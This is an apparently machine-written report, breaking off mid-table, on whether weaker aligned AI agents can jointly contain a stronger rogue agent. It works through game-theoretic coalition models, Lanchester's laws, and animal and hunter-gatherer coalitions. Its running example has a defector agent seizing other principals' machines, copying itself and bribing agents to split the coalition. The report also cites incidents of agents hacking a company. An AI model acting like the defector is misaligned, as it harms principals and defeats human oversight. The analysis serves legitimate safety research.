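# When weaker aligned AI agents can hold together a coalition against a stronger defector

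## The question and a four-agent example

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It may browse the web, write and run code, spend money and bargain with other agents. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, and an *aligned* agent reliably pursues what its principal wants. Suppose that several aligned agents share a network with one misaligned agent, the *defector*, which breaks the rules the others keep and is more capable than any one of them. The others seek *containment*, which means stopping the defector from getting its way by blocking, excluding or disabling it. None of them can contain the defector alone. When can they do it together, and when does the attempt fail or the coalition break up?

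Political scientists have long asked this question about states that face a rising power, and biologists have asked it about animals that live under a dominant one. It matters for AI partly because a popular argument for optimism assumes a favourable answer.

### The hope that good AIs will stop bad ones

The best-known advocate of that argument is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. In January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, a TIME interviewer asked him what would happen if a human with an urge to dominate programmed that urge into an AI. LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that "smarter, good AIs" would take down the badly behaved ones, much as police and armies deal with people.

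LeCun gave the reasoning behind the slogan on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He expects progress to be gradual, with many groups building AI systems and some making theirs controllable. He also expects breakthroughs to spread fast, because people change employers and because others start working on something once they know it is possible. He says that others reproduced AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, within three months. He concludes that bad people will not have better technology than good people. An AI built to manipulate voters, for example, would have to get past each voter's own assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat the message as spam.

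In a more recent version, *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist and science-fiction writer Naam (2026) contrasts a "Singleton" world, whose safety depends on one superbly designed AI, with a "Plural" world, whose safety comes from the checks and balances of widely spread capabilities. In a November interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam adds that people should use one another's AIs to check one another's AIs. He mainly fears the concentration of power in human hands, a fear he thinks history supports far better than the fear of runaway AI.

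In its strongest form, the hope requires many agents of roughly similar ability, most of them well behaved and each able to notice and resist a bad one. It doesn't require a guardian stronger than every possible offender, because an offender would have to beat all of these agents and would seldom be much more capable than any of them.

A more capable agent may beat the others one at a time, or divide them. LeCun's phrase was "*smarter*, good AIs", and the police analogy is much less comforting if the good AIs are not smarter. The interviewer from TIME objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of freely available AI. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons although the police have the legal monopoly. That is a fair point about weapons, but it overlooks organisation. Police officers answer to one command, are paid to take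 risks, and can call for help that is under orders to come. A handful of agents with different owners would have to create all of that themselves, possibly while the defector was trying to stop them.

Naam in effect conceded that the hope has a limit when, asked what would change his mind, he named a world in which one AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". An online explainer, *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, sets two conditions. People must learn to align the defending AI reliably, and that AI must keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned rival. According to the forum writer Thiessen, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, often responds to this hope by saying that AIs will coordinate with one another and not with humans. Thiessen finds it more intuitive to object that attack and defence are asymmetrical.

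LeCun now emphasizes prevention instead. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he dismissed worry over recent incidents with rogue agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run agents, and called the incidents "totally preventable". He may be right about the cause. But nobody needs a coalition if the sandboxes hold, so this report covers what happens after one has failed.

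### Three senses of "aligned"

Whether good AIs would form a coalition depends a lot on what "good" means. The word has at least three possible meanings, which differ in how many conflicts among the AIs they rule out.

Some agents may share a single goal. These *shared-goal agents* rank all outcomes and gambles the same way. Several agents working for one hospital might come close if training had given them only the hospital's aims. Shared-goal agents have no conflicts of interest, so none of them minds who does the dangerous part of the job, who gets the credit or which of them the defector destroys, except where it affects the goal.

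Aligned agents that share a goal can still fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this *miscoordination* and distinguishes it from *conflict*, in which agents fail to cooperate because they have different goals. Two agents may choose plans that are each sensible but undermine each other, as when one cuts the network link that the other needs to lock the defector out. Or one agent may see the break-in while the other does not, and the second may mistake the first for the attacker.

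Agents may instead be loyal to separate principals. This is probably the more realistic case, since companies and governments buy agents to serve themselves. Even copies of one model have separate principals when they work for different customers. A loyal agent has no conflict with its own principal and wants nothing for itself, so the defector cannot bribe it with personal gains. But the principals still have conflicts with each other, and a faithful agent will carry these into its dealings with other agents. Suppose the defector offers to leave one shipping company alone and attack only its competitor. An agent that serves only the first company has some reason to accept, and the better aligned it is, the less any sympathy for the competitor will hold it back. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if the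 actors' interests diverge.

A weaker sense of "aligned" covers agents that merely keep rules. They do not lie, break into systems or take what belongs to others, so they need not fear theft or fraud from one another. They can still compete in any way the rules permit. They can also do nothing while another agent breaks the rules, because few rules require an agent to stop someone else's violations.

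*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, a 2026 essay by Bariach and Harry Law, illustrates the problem with a hundred fishing boats. A radio warning reports whales ahead. Ninety boats turn back and ten carry on, and by the afternoon only the ten have a catch. Fewer boats may turn back the next time. The ninety followed the rule but did nothing to stop or punish the ten. This thought experiment cannot show how AI agents would behave, but it illustrates that keeping a rule and enforcing it are separate acts with separate burdens. Bariach and Law expect agents to face the same problem without harbourmasters, fines or reputations.

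From here on, an aligned agent means one that reliably pursues what its principal wants, whether or not other agents want the same thing. An agent that only follows rules does not count as aligned.

### Games, payoffs and coalitions

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A *game* specifies the agents, the actions open to each, what each knows when it acts, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. A *payoff* is a number for how well an outcome serves an agent's goal. It includes everything that matters to the agent, such as what it gives up to act and any concern it has for others. An aligned agent's payoff depends on what its principal wants.

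Suppose two agents, X and Y, can shut out an intruder together but not alone. Success adds 6 to each agent's payoff, and taking part subtracts 2. The table gives X's payoff first.

| | Y joins | Y stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **X joins** | 4, 4 | −2, 0 |
| **X stays out** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Leaving aside choices made at random, this game has two equilibria. In one, both agents join, and an agent that pulls out drops from 4 to 0. In the other, both stay out, and an agent that joins alone drops from 0 to −2. Both agents would prefer the first, so an equilibrium can be a bad outcome.

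X and Y can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal and have no conflict of interest. Suppose each cares about the sum of their two payoffs. Each then values joint success at 8, a lone attempt at −2 and inaction at 0. If one expects the other to do nothing, it does best to do nothing too, so inaction by both remains an equilibrium.

A *coalition* is a group of agents that act together. For convenience, a single agent also counts as a coalition. Two branches of game theory deal with different questions about coalitions.

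*Cooperative game theory* studies what groups can secure. It usually assigns each coalition *S* a number *v*(*S*), the largest total its members can guarantee themselves by acting together, whatever outsiders do. For the game above, *v*(X) = 0, *v*(Y) = 0 and *v*(X, Y) = 8. The theory assumes that members can make binding agreements, and usually that they can divide the total as they like. The aim is then to find divisions that no group has reason to reject.

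*Non-cooperative game theory* is the study of what each agent will choose. It allows binding agreements only if signing one is a move in the game. The name is a little misleading because the theory covers plenty of cooperation, but it has to explain that cooperation through each agent's individual choices.

The cooperative description records that X and Y are worth 8 together but leaves out the equilibrium in which neither joins. The non-cooperative description includes that equilibrium, but its answers depend on details that may be hard to know in a real case. For example, if X moves first and Y can see it, the deadlock disappears, because Y does better by joining once X has, and X can foresee this. Who moves first and who can see it would depend on how the system is built.

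### Agents A, B, C and D

This report uses one example throughout, in which four agents share a computing network. A, B and C are aligned and have strengths 3, 4 and 5. D, the defector, has strength 10 and has begun to take over machines and accounts that belong to other agents' principals.

*Strength* here means an agent's capacity to prevail in a conflict. For AI agents it might come from computing power, hacking skill, speed, money or access. Writing it as one number is a simplification. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligence consists of many skills, so one cannot simply say which of two systems has more. That is a reason to distrust a single number for strength, though a weaker one if the number only measures who would win one particular kind of contest. Still, an agent might be a 10 at breaking into servers and a 2 at persuading a bank to freeze an account, and the example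 hides this. The four numbers also don't determine how strengths combine, such as whether A and B together fight as a 7, or as more or less.

Four agents can form eleven coalitions of two or more members, and seven of these include D, the defector. The other agents can therefore have D as a partner as well as an opponent.

In this example, all four agents know how strong each one is, and A, B and C know that D is the defector. Neither assumption would be safe in a real case.

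Even if the agents' strengths stay the same, the problem changes with the sense in which A, B and C are aligned. Suppose the side opposing D will lose one agent in any fight. If A, B and C share a goal, they would sacrifice whichever agent was least needed to achieve it. If they have separate principals, each principal would want someone else's agent to be lost, and the three might argue about it until it was too late to stop D. If they are aligned only in the sense that they follow rules, they might have no reason to fight at all.

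Here, a coalition against D is *stable* if it forms, wins and stays together afterwards. It may never form, because each agent waits for the others, as X and Y can. It may form and lose, because even perfect loyalty doesn't make its members stronger. Or it may win and then break up. With D disabled, C is the strongest agent left, and an alliance against D need not include any promise about how C will treat A. If A, B and C have only locked D out, they must also continue to keep it out, and each would rather another did that work. Agents that look ahead will consider these risks before joining. If A expects the others to expel it after the victory, A has a reason not to join, and the coalition may never form.

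The questions that follow from this come in a natural order:

1. How do strengths combine, and how many of the weaker agents does it take to beat D?
2. Can the members divide the gains and costs so that no group does better by leaving, and what keeps an agent from staying out and enjoying the result?
3. Without binding promises, what stops some of the winners from throwing out the rest?
4. How might D split the coalition, or recruit one of its own?
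5. Why would an agent pay to punish a wrong done to someone else?
6. How does each agent come to know that the others will act?
7. Which commitments can one agent make that another can check?
8. How do the agents find out who the defector is without ganging up on an innocent one?
9. Do present AI agents in fact resist a defector?
10. Which of these conditions have to hold together for containment to last?

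## When numbers make up for strength

A, B and C have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and D has a strength of 10. Whether the three can beat D together depends on how strengths combine in that kind of contest. Three people can push a car that none of them could move alone, but three weak chess players who confer over every move may still play little better than the best of them.

### Adding and squaring

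The simplest rule is to add the agents' strengths together. *N* agents of strength *s* then have a combined strength of *Ns*, and they outmatch a defector of strength *S* when *N* is greater than *S*/*s*. If the defector is 100 times as strong as each agent, 100 agents would only match it.

*Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916), by a British engineer, gives a reason to expect better odds. Swordsmen usually fight one against one, so an army gains little by bringing its whole force against half of the enemy, but many soldiers with guns can fire at the same target. Lanchester calculated that if 1,000 soldiers with guns meet 1,000 equally good ones who arrive in two groups of 500, the concentrated army loses about 134 men destroying the first group and a total of 293 destroying both.

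The calculation rests on two equations. Let *b* and *r* be the numbers of soldiers in a Blue and a Red army. Each Blue soldier knocks out *k* Red soldiers per unit of time, and each Red soldier knocks out *c* Blue ones:

d*b*/d*t* = −*cr*  and  d*r*/d*t* = −*kb*

So *kb*² − *cr*² stays the same throughout the battle. If it starts above zero, Red runs out of soldiers while Blue still has some. An army's strength is therefore the quality of its soldiers multiplied by the *square* of their number, a rule military analysts call Lanchester's square law. An army half the size of its enemy needs soldiers four times as effective to match it.

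By this rule, *N* agents of strength *s* have a combined strength of *N*²*s*, so they outmatch a defector of strength *S* when *N* is greater than the square root of *S*/*s*. If the defector is 100 times as strong as each agent, ten agents can match it, whereas it would take a hundred if their strengths simply added.

Applying the two rules to A, B and C also requires converting strengths into chances of winning. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) calculates a side's chance as its strength divided by the total strength of both sides. For the square law, it calculates the strength of a coalition of *n* members with unequal strengths as their average strength times *n*². The table gives the results against D.

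| Coalition | Strength by addition | Chance | Strength by square law | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 5 | 33% | 5 | 33% |
| A and B | 7 | 41% | 14 | 58% |
| B and C | 9 | 47% | 18 | 64% |
| A, B and C | 12 | 55% | 36 | 78% |

The *quorum* is the smallest number of agents that must act together for containment to succeed. If the threshold is a better than even chance of success, the quorum is three under addition and two under the square law. That difference may matter more than the gap between a 55% and a 78% chance of success. Under addition, D needs to keep only one of the three from taking part, and can choose whichever is easiest to bribe, delay or disable. Under the square law, the other two would still have a better than even chance.

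### Why the members must fight at the same time

The square law holds only if all the members can engage D at once while D has to divide its effort among them. To see why, suppose that each agent does damage to D every hour equal to its strength until D disables it. D collapses when the total damage reaches 10, and it needs an hour of full effort to disable any one agent. The table gives the most damage that A, B and C could do before D had disabled them all.

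| How D fights | Possible damage |
|---|---|
| It spreads its effort evenly, so that all three last three hours | 12 × 3 = 36 |
| All three attack, and it disables C first, then B, then A | 5 + (4 × 2) + (3 × 3) = 22 |
| It catches each of them alone | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 |
| One attack disables all three within the first hour | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 |

The square law's figure of 36 is thus a best case for the coalition, in which D fights unwisely. Lanchester warned that a law based on averages does not hold strictly for small numbers. If D can catch the agents separately, numbers help only because the damage each agent does adds up. That advantage disappears if D can also repair itself between encounters, because then no agent builds on the damage done by the last, and even C does only 5.

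The formula for chances gives agents caught alone better odds. If D must beat A, B and C in turn, recovering fully each time, it wins all three fights with a probability of 10/13 × 10/14 × 10/15, or 37%. The three therefore stop it 63% of the time, compared with 55% when they fight together under addition. This odd result arises because the formula gives A, at 3 against 10, a 23% chance of winning alone. *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, a set of lecture slides by Gavrilets, includes a more general version that raises each strength to a power measuring how decisive an advantage is. With a power of 4, the three stop D only 9% of the time if they meet it separately. Together they stop it 67% of the time under addition and 99% under the square law. Fighting together therefore matters more for the weaker agents when the stronger side wins more reliably.

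Real fights do not always follow the square law. In the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price tested it on data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not obey it, and that attack and defence behave differently. Terrain also affects how much numbers help. For *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023), Lymbery and colleagues staged battles in a computer game and then between ants. Small armies of large ants did better against large armies of small ants when the ground was complex. Lymbery explained in CSIRO's *Ant wars* that a large army has trouble surrounding its opponents in tunnels or alleyways.

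A computer network can also have bottlenecks. If the only route to D's machines runs through one gateway that handles one request at a time, A, B and C have to queue, and D may be able to choose where to defend itself.

### Coalitions against a dominant animal

Biologists have studied the same contest in animal groups where one strong individual takes what it likes from the rest. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara, 2024) reviews an influential model by Pandit and van Schaik of coalitions that male primates form to stop a top-ranking male from monopolising mates. Such a *levelling coalition* forms if it is both feasible, meaning strong enough to defeat the top male, and profitable, meaning that every member gains more than it loses. Addition and the square law can show only whether a coalition is feasible, and many feasible coalitions presumably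 never form because some member would lose more than it gained by joining.

Ihara tabulates 19 counts of coalitions among male monkeys and chimpanzees, covering about 2,400 coalitions. About 18% of these united lower-ranking males against a higher-ranking one, while nearly half united higher-ranking males against one below them. These averages deserve little weight because almost half of the coalitions come from a single study of bonnet macaques. The share of coalitions directed upwards varies widely, from 3% to 62%, and it was 8 of 13 and 5 of 19 in two studies of chimpanzees. Weak animals can combine against a strong one, but in most of these populations this isn't the usual kind of coalition.

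To find out why individuals join forces in some groups and not in others, Gavrilets and colleagues simulated individuals too simple to work out whether they would win a conflict. When two individuals start a conflict, each of the others notices it with a fixed probability, called *awareness*. Those that notice may help one side, and are more likely to help an individual they already like. Individuals like each other more after winning together and less after fighting on opposite sides. These feelings fade with time.

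No alliances formed in small groups or in groups with low awareness. A slight increase in group size or awareness then suddenly produced at least one strong alliance whose members always supported one another. These alliances usually lasted, and an individual's success came to depend on the size and strength of its alliance and only weakly on its own fighting ability.

Two limitations should temper any optimism about AI agents based on these results. The groups had 10 to 30 members, far more than the three agents A, B and C, and agents on separate systems may seldom see one another's fights. Alliances also did not always restrain the strong, because a group could split into several alliances, and the members of one could do far better than the members of another. A single alliance of the whole group could emerge within several generations when newcomers inherited the social ties of a parent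 or role model.

Those simulated individuals helped without weighing the risk to themselves. In the 2012 paper *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, Gavrilets examined a harder case, in which a bully tries to take a resource from its owner and a bystander decides whether to help the victim. The bystander risks injury and gets no share of the resource, so it can benefit only indirectly. If reproductive success rises more than proportionally with wealth, every gain by a rich individual lowers everyone else's relative standing, so a bystander benefits when the bully fails to take the resource.

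Gavrilets found that this benefit can lead animals to evolve a readiness to help victims, but only if coalitions are very effective against bullies. The slides by Gavrilets define a coalition's strength as its members' average strength times the number of members raised to a power, where a power of 1 gives addition and a power of 2 gives the square law. Helping evolved when the power was at least 3. At a power of 3, two equal partners are as strong as eight individuals, compared with four under the square law. Even then, some bullying persisted.

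The requirement doesn't necessarily apply to AI agents. It is how effective a coalition must be before a bystander with no direct stake evolves a willingness to help. If D is going to attack A's principal next, A has a direct stake and should be willing to help at much worse odds. But an agent whose principal is in no danger is much like the bystander, and the square law might not be enough to make it willing to help.

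Among humans, the best evidence that the weak can restrain the strong comes from nomadic hunter-gatherers. *Hierarchy in the Forest*, by the anthropologist Boehm, describes present-day hunting bands as egalitarian and traces their politics to an ancestral ape whose lower-ranking members probably formed coalitions to gradually reduce the power of bullies. Such bands typically number 20 to 30 people, according to *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017). They deal with a would-be boss through ridicule, ostracism, exile and, at the extreme, execution.

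Calmettes and Weiss argue that language caused the change from ape hierarchies. Their simulation contains 15 men who want to dominate and resent being dominated. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths multiplied by a "gossip factor", which represents how well they can talk and plan together. When the factor's maximum was below about 0.15, a single dominant man always ruled. Between 0.15 and 0.35, power alternated between a single dominant man and a coalition of all 15. Above 0.35, the coalition ruled permanently. No smaller coalition ever ruled.

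The strengths of A, B and C add up to 12 against D's 10, so their factor would have to exceed 10/12, or 0.83. If poor communication wasted more than a sixth of their strength, D would be the stronger side. The 15 men could waste far more and still be the stronger side, because even the strongest of them had only a modest share of the group's total strength.

Two of the simulation's assumptions are more optimistic than real life. The first is that coordination barely gets harder as a coalition grows. The gossip factor drops by only about 1% as a coalition grows to 15, but the difficulty may increase more in real groups. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (2026) reviews quantitative studies of fights between animal groups and confirms that larger groups usually win. It also examines an exception in vervet monkeys, where larger groups spread out more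 and spread-out groups win less often. The paper's mathematical model shows that such coordination problems can cancel the advantage of numbers.

The other difficulty is free riders, who join a coalition but hang back in a fight. Calmettes and Weiss represented them by multiplying each coalition's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, which only moved the switch to equality from a gossip factor of 0.15 to 0.18. But the simulation kept generating new coalitions, each with a new random number, and the one that finally ruled always had a number above 0.95, meaning it had almost no free riders. A, B and C are a single fixed group, so they can't keep trying new coalitions until they find one like that.

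A more basic reason to be careful with the human case is also that no hunter is ten times as dangerous as his neighbours, and even the strongest has to sleep. Hunter-gatherers show that groups can keep slightly stronger individuals in check for generations, but this is little evidence that they could do the same to an opponent as strong as several of them combined.

### Where numbers may not help AI agents

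Some tasks require a minimum level of skill, and agents below it fail no matter how many of them try. In a contest of that kind, a coalition is only as strong as its best member, so A, B and C together would have C's strength of 5 and a 33% chance of winning.

A recent test illustrates the idea. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attempts by three OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had not planted any weaknesses for the models to find.

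The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about how a strong attacker fares against passive defences, but none about how it fares against a coalition of other agents.

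Repeated failures also don't prove that a task is impossible for a weaker model. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1%, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success, but if *p* is 0, no number of attempts would help. A handful of failed runs can't distinguish these cases, and a large team of Sol agents that pooled its findings might do better than any single run. On other tasks, the weaker model does succeed, but less often. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular on a different set of hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

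So whether weaker agents can contain D depends partly on which tasks containment requires. Working out how D broke in may take skill that only D has, but cancelling its passwords or cutting the power to its server may take permission rather than special skill. A weak agent with access to those controls could then do what many stronger agents without access could not, unless D has already taken over the controls.

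Shared weaknesses can also make a large coalition much weaker than its size suggests. Suppose D has an attack with an even chance of working on any given agent. The chance that it disables all ten agents in a coalition is 1 in 1,024 if they differ enough for their failures to be independent, but 1 in 2 if they are copies of one model with the same flaw. The last row of the earlier table shows this second case, where a single attack disables everyone. Copies are also likely to share blind spots, so a trick that fools one may fool all. A coalition of varied models is safer in this respect, even if some of its members are weaker.

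D can also add to its numbers by copying itself. With two copies of D, the chance that A, B and C win falls from 55% to 38% under addition and from 78% to 47% under the square law. With three, it is 29% under either rule, because both sides have three members. Copying needs computing power but may not cost much. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The defenders can copy themselves too, if their principals allow it and pay for it, so a lot may depend on who starts first.

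Even a single defector may grow stronger while the others deliberate. Suppose D's strength doubles every day. A, B and C then outmatch it for only about six hours if strengths simply add, or about 44 hours under the square law. A fourth agent of strength 4 would raise their total by a third, from 12 to 16, but D also grows by a third in about ten hours. If the newcomer takes longer than that to arrive, waiting will have worsened the coalition's odds. A coalition that needs a day to reach agreement might do better with fewer members and a plan made beforehand.

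Thiessen's objection that attack and defence are asymmetrical also applies here. The *offence-defence balance* is the relative difficulty of attacking and defending. Defenders have to guard every way in, while an intruder needs only one, so the defenders must divide their strength much as Lanchester's losing army did. Even after the coalition has found D and gone on the attack, it may not have the advantage. If one surviving copy is enough for D to start again, the coalition has to find them all. With ten copies and a 90% chance of finding each, it would find every one only 35% of the time.

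The last difficulty is a legal one, because D can use stolen machines and money and aligned agents whose principals obey the law can't. If strengths add, A, B and C can spare only a sixth of theirs. They do have some advantages over D, such as legitimate credit, help from the police and the cooperation of the companies that run the servers. The more serious constraint may be that each agent has permission to act only on its own principal's machines. If D attacks A's machines first, B and C may have to wait until it reaches theirs, so D could fight the three one at a time. Their principals could prevent this by agreeing in advance that each agent may act on the others' machines in an emergency.

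## Core stability and the temptation to stay out

If strengths add, A, B and C outmatch D by 12 to 10, but only if all three take part. Each may do better by accepting a larger share of the winnings from D, if D offers one, or by staying out while the others fight. Cooperative game theory has an exact test for whether better offers can break up a coalition, and economists who study environmental treaties have another for whether its members would rather stay out.

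### Blocking and the core

The function *v*, which gives each coalition *S* the total that its members can guarantee themselves, is the game's *characteristic function*. Let *N* be the set of all the agents. A *payoff vector* gives each agent *i* an amount *x*ᵢ, and these amounts add up to *v*(*N*), the value of everyone working together. A coalition *blocks* a payoff vector if its members' amounts add up to less than the coalition could get alone, because they could then leave and divide the difference so that each of them gained. The *core* is the set of payoff vectors that no coalition blocks:

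Σ *x*ᵢ over all *i* in *S* ≥ *v*(*S*), for every coalition *S*

*On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) credits the idea to papers that Lloyd Shapley and Donald Gillies wrote in the 1950s.

*On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025) gives an example with three players. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 lose 10, 15 and 20. Players 1 and 2 together lose 22, players 1 and 3 lose 28, and players 2 and 3 lose 32. All three together lose 35. If they divide that loss as 8, 12 and 15, each player loses less than it would alone and each pair loses less than it would as a pair, so the division is in the core. If all three together lost 100 instead, no division would be in the core.

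The core can therefore be empty, and then some group always has a reason to leave, however the agents divide the total. Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, found the condition that decides it. Bludov and Musin explain the condition in terms of time. Each agent has one unit of time and can split it among several coalitions. A coalition *S* runs for a fraction λ(*S*) of the time, and every member has to give it that fraction. The weights λ are *balanced* if they use up each agent's time exactly, so that for every agent the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if

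Σ λ(*S*)*v*(*S*) ≤ *v*(*N*), for every set of balanced weights

In words, the core exists when no timetable of part-time coalitions would produce more than everyone working together full time.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If some payoff vector is in the core, we can multiply each coalition's inequality by its weight and add the results. Each agent's amount then has a total weight of 1, so the amounts add up to *v*(*N*), which must be at least the weighted sum of the coalitions' values. The other half is harder, and Bondareva derived it from the theory of linear programming. In the example with losses, the three pairs could each run for half the time and lose a total of 41, which is worse than 35 but much better than 100.

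### A prize that nobody can keep

Now suppose that A, B, C and D compete for a prize worth 1, such as control of the network, and that any group with more than half of the total strength of 22 wins it. Four winning groups need every one of their members: A, B and C together, with a strength of 12, and D paired with A, B or C, with strengths of 13, 14 and 15 respectively. Here D is the strongest of four bargainers rather than an outlaw, and the others are free to join it.

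The core of this game is empty. A, B and C can win the whole prize together, so they block any division that gives D a share. If D gets nothing, A and D block any division that gives A less than the whole prize, and B and D block any that gives B less than the whole prize. A and B cannot both get the whole prize, so no division is stable.

The theorem gives the same answer. If each of the three pairs that include D has a weight of 1/3, and the group of A, B and C has a weight of 2/3, the weights are balanced: D's add up to 3 × 1/3 = 1, and each other agent's add up to 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. All four groups are worth 1, so the weighted sum of their values is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 5/3, which is more than the 1 that all four agents could get together.

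For example, A, B and C might start by agreeing to take a third each. D offers A half, and A accepts. B then offers to join D for 0.4, which leaves D with 0.6. A and C now have nothing, so A proposes that B should have 0.45, C 0.3 and A itself 0.25, and all three gain. D has nothing again and makes C an offer. The bargaining has no natural end, although a deadline or exhaustion could stop it at any point.

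An outsider could pay the agents to stay together. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the *cost of stability* as the smallest outside payment that would give all the agents a reason to do so. Here it is 2/3, which raises the total to 5/3. The only stable division gives D 2/3 and each of the others 1/3, so the cheapest way to keep all the agents together pays D the most. Keeping A, B and C together *against* D is much more expensive. If D gets nothing, it can offer any one of them almost the whole prize, so each would need at least 1 to be sure of staying. That requires a total of 3, so their principals would have to add 2 to the prize of 1.

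Game theorists call a game with this structure an *apex game*. The sociologist Pamela Oliver used it for a laboratory experiment on collective action in *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, because the weak players face an awkward choice between competing to become the strong player's partner and forming an alliance that needs all of them.

It is less clear how much the core matters to real bargainers. In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining Experiment*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) tested whether the existence of a core affects which coalitions people form, and they report in their subtitle that "the weakest coalition is ignored". If bargainers overlook a coalition, its power to block has no practical effect. That might make bargaining more stable, but it would be bad for containment if A, B and C overlooked the coalition of all three.

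### What alignment contributes

Suppose instead that no aligned agent gains anything by siding with D. A and D could still win together, but the victory would give A nothing it wants. The group of A, B and C is then worth 1, and any smaller group of them is worth 0.

Bachrach and colleagues state that in games where each coalition wins either everything or nothing, the core is empty unless at least one agent is indispensable, meaning that no coalition can win without it. If any agents are indispensable, the core consists of all the ways of dividing the prize among them alone. No agent was indispensable in the original game, but A, B and C all are now, so any division of the prize among the three is in the core.

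This comparison is this report's own illustration, not a result from the literature. Both versions have the same four strengths and the same rule for winning. Only the agents' motives have changed, but no offer can now break a coalition that was previously vulnerable to any good one. Alignment can therefore help hold a coalition together without making any agent stronger.

The assumption is demanding, though. An agent loyal to a separate principal may well gain from siding with D if its principal would, as with the shipping company whose competitor D offers to attack. Suppose D can tempt only A. The winning groups are then A with D, and A with B and C. Only A belongs to both, so only A is indispensable, and the core contains a single division, in which A takes the whole prize. B and C, which D could never tempt, get nothing. If D can tempt both A and B, no agent is indispensable and the core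 is empty again.

Extra strength can also make a coalition less stable. Under the square law, any two of A, B and C have a better than even chance against D. If any two were sure to win, they would not need the third, and each pair would block any division that gave it less than the whole prize. The three pairs' shares would then have to total at least 3. Each agent is in two pairs, so the three agents' shares would have to total at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1. The core would therefore be empty, even though none of the three would ever join D.

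Even when the core is non-empty, the agents can disagree about how to divide the coalition's value. With three indispensable agents, a division of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 is as stable as an equal one. Each agent can threaten to leave unless it gets nearly everything, and D may be growing while they bargain. Agents that share a goal would not have this dispute.

### Agents that care who is in their group

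So far the agents could divide the prize in any way they liked. AI agents may be unable to do this, either because they have no authority to pay each other or because what each gets depends only on who its partners are. A *hedonic game* describes this case. Each agent ranks the groups it could belong to based only on who is in them. An outcome is a *partition*, which puts every agent into exactly one group, possibly alone. A partition is *core-stable* if no set of agents could form a new group that all of them strictly prefer to their current groups. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez introduced the formal model, as did Bogomolnaia and Jackson in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002).

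Some hedonic games have no core-stable partition, but one always exists if the agents share a *common ranking*, a single list of all possible groups, from best to worst, that agrees with every agent's own preferences. Joseph Farrell and Suzanne Scotchmer found this in 1988 for partnerships that divide their earnings equally. Pycia (2010), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, retells their argument. The group at the top of the list forms first. None of its members can do better elsewhere, so none will leave to form another group. The next group is the best one that the remaining agents can form. Its members could do better only with someone from the first group, and nobody in that group will join them. This process repeats until every agent has a place. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya (2023) note that this also makes stable partitions efficient to find, which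 would matter to agents with little time to form a coalition.

A stable partition is not necessarily a good one. In the prize game where the others are willing to join D, a fixed rule could instead decide how the winners share the prize. The table compares two such rules.

| Winning group | Total strength | Equal shares | Shares in proportion to strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | 0.33 each | A 0.25, B 0.33, C 0.42 |
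| A and D | 13 | 0.5 each | A 0.23, D 0.77 |
| B and D | 14 | 0.5 each | B 0.29, D 0.71 |
| C and D | 15 | 0.5 each | C 0.33, D 0.67 |

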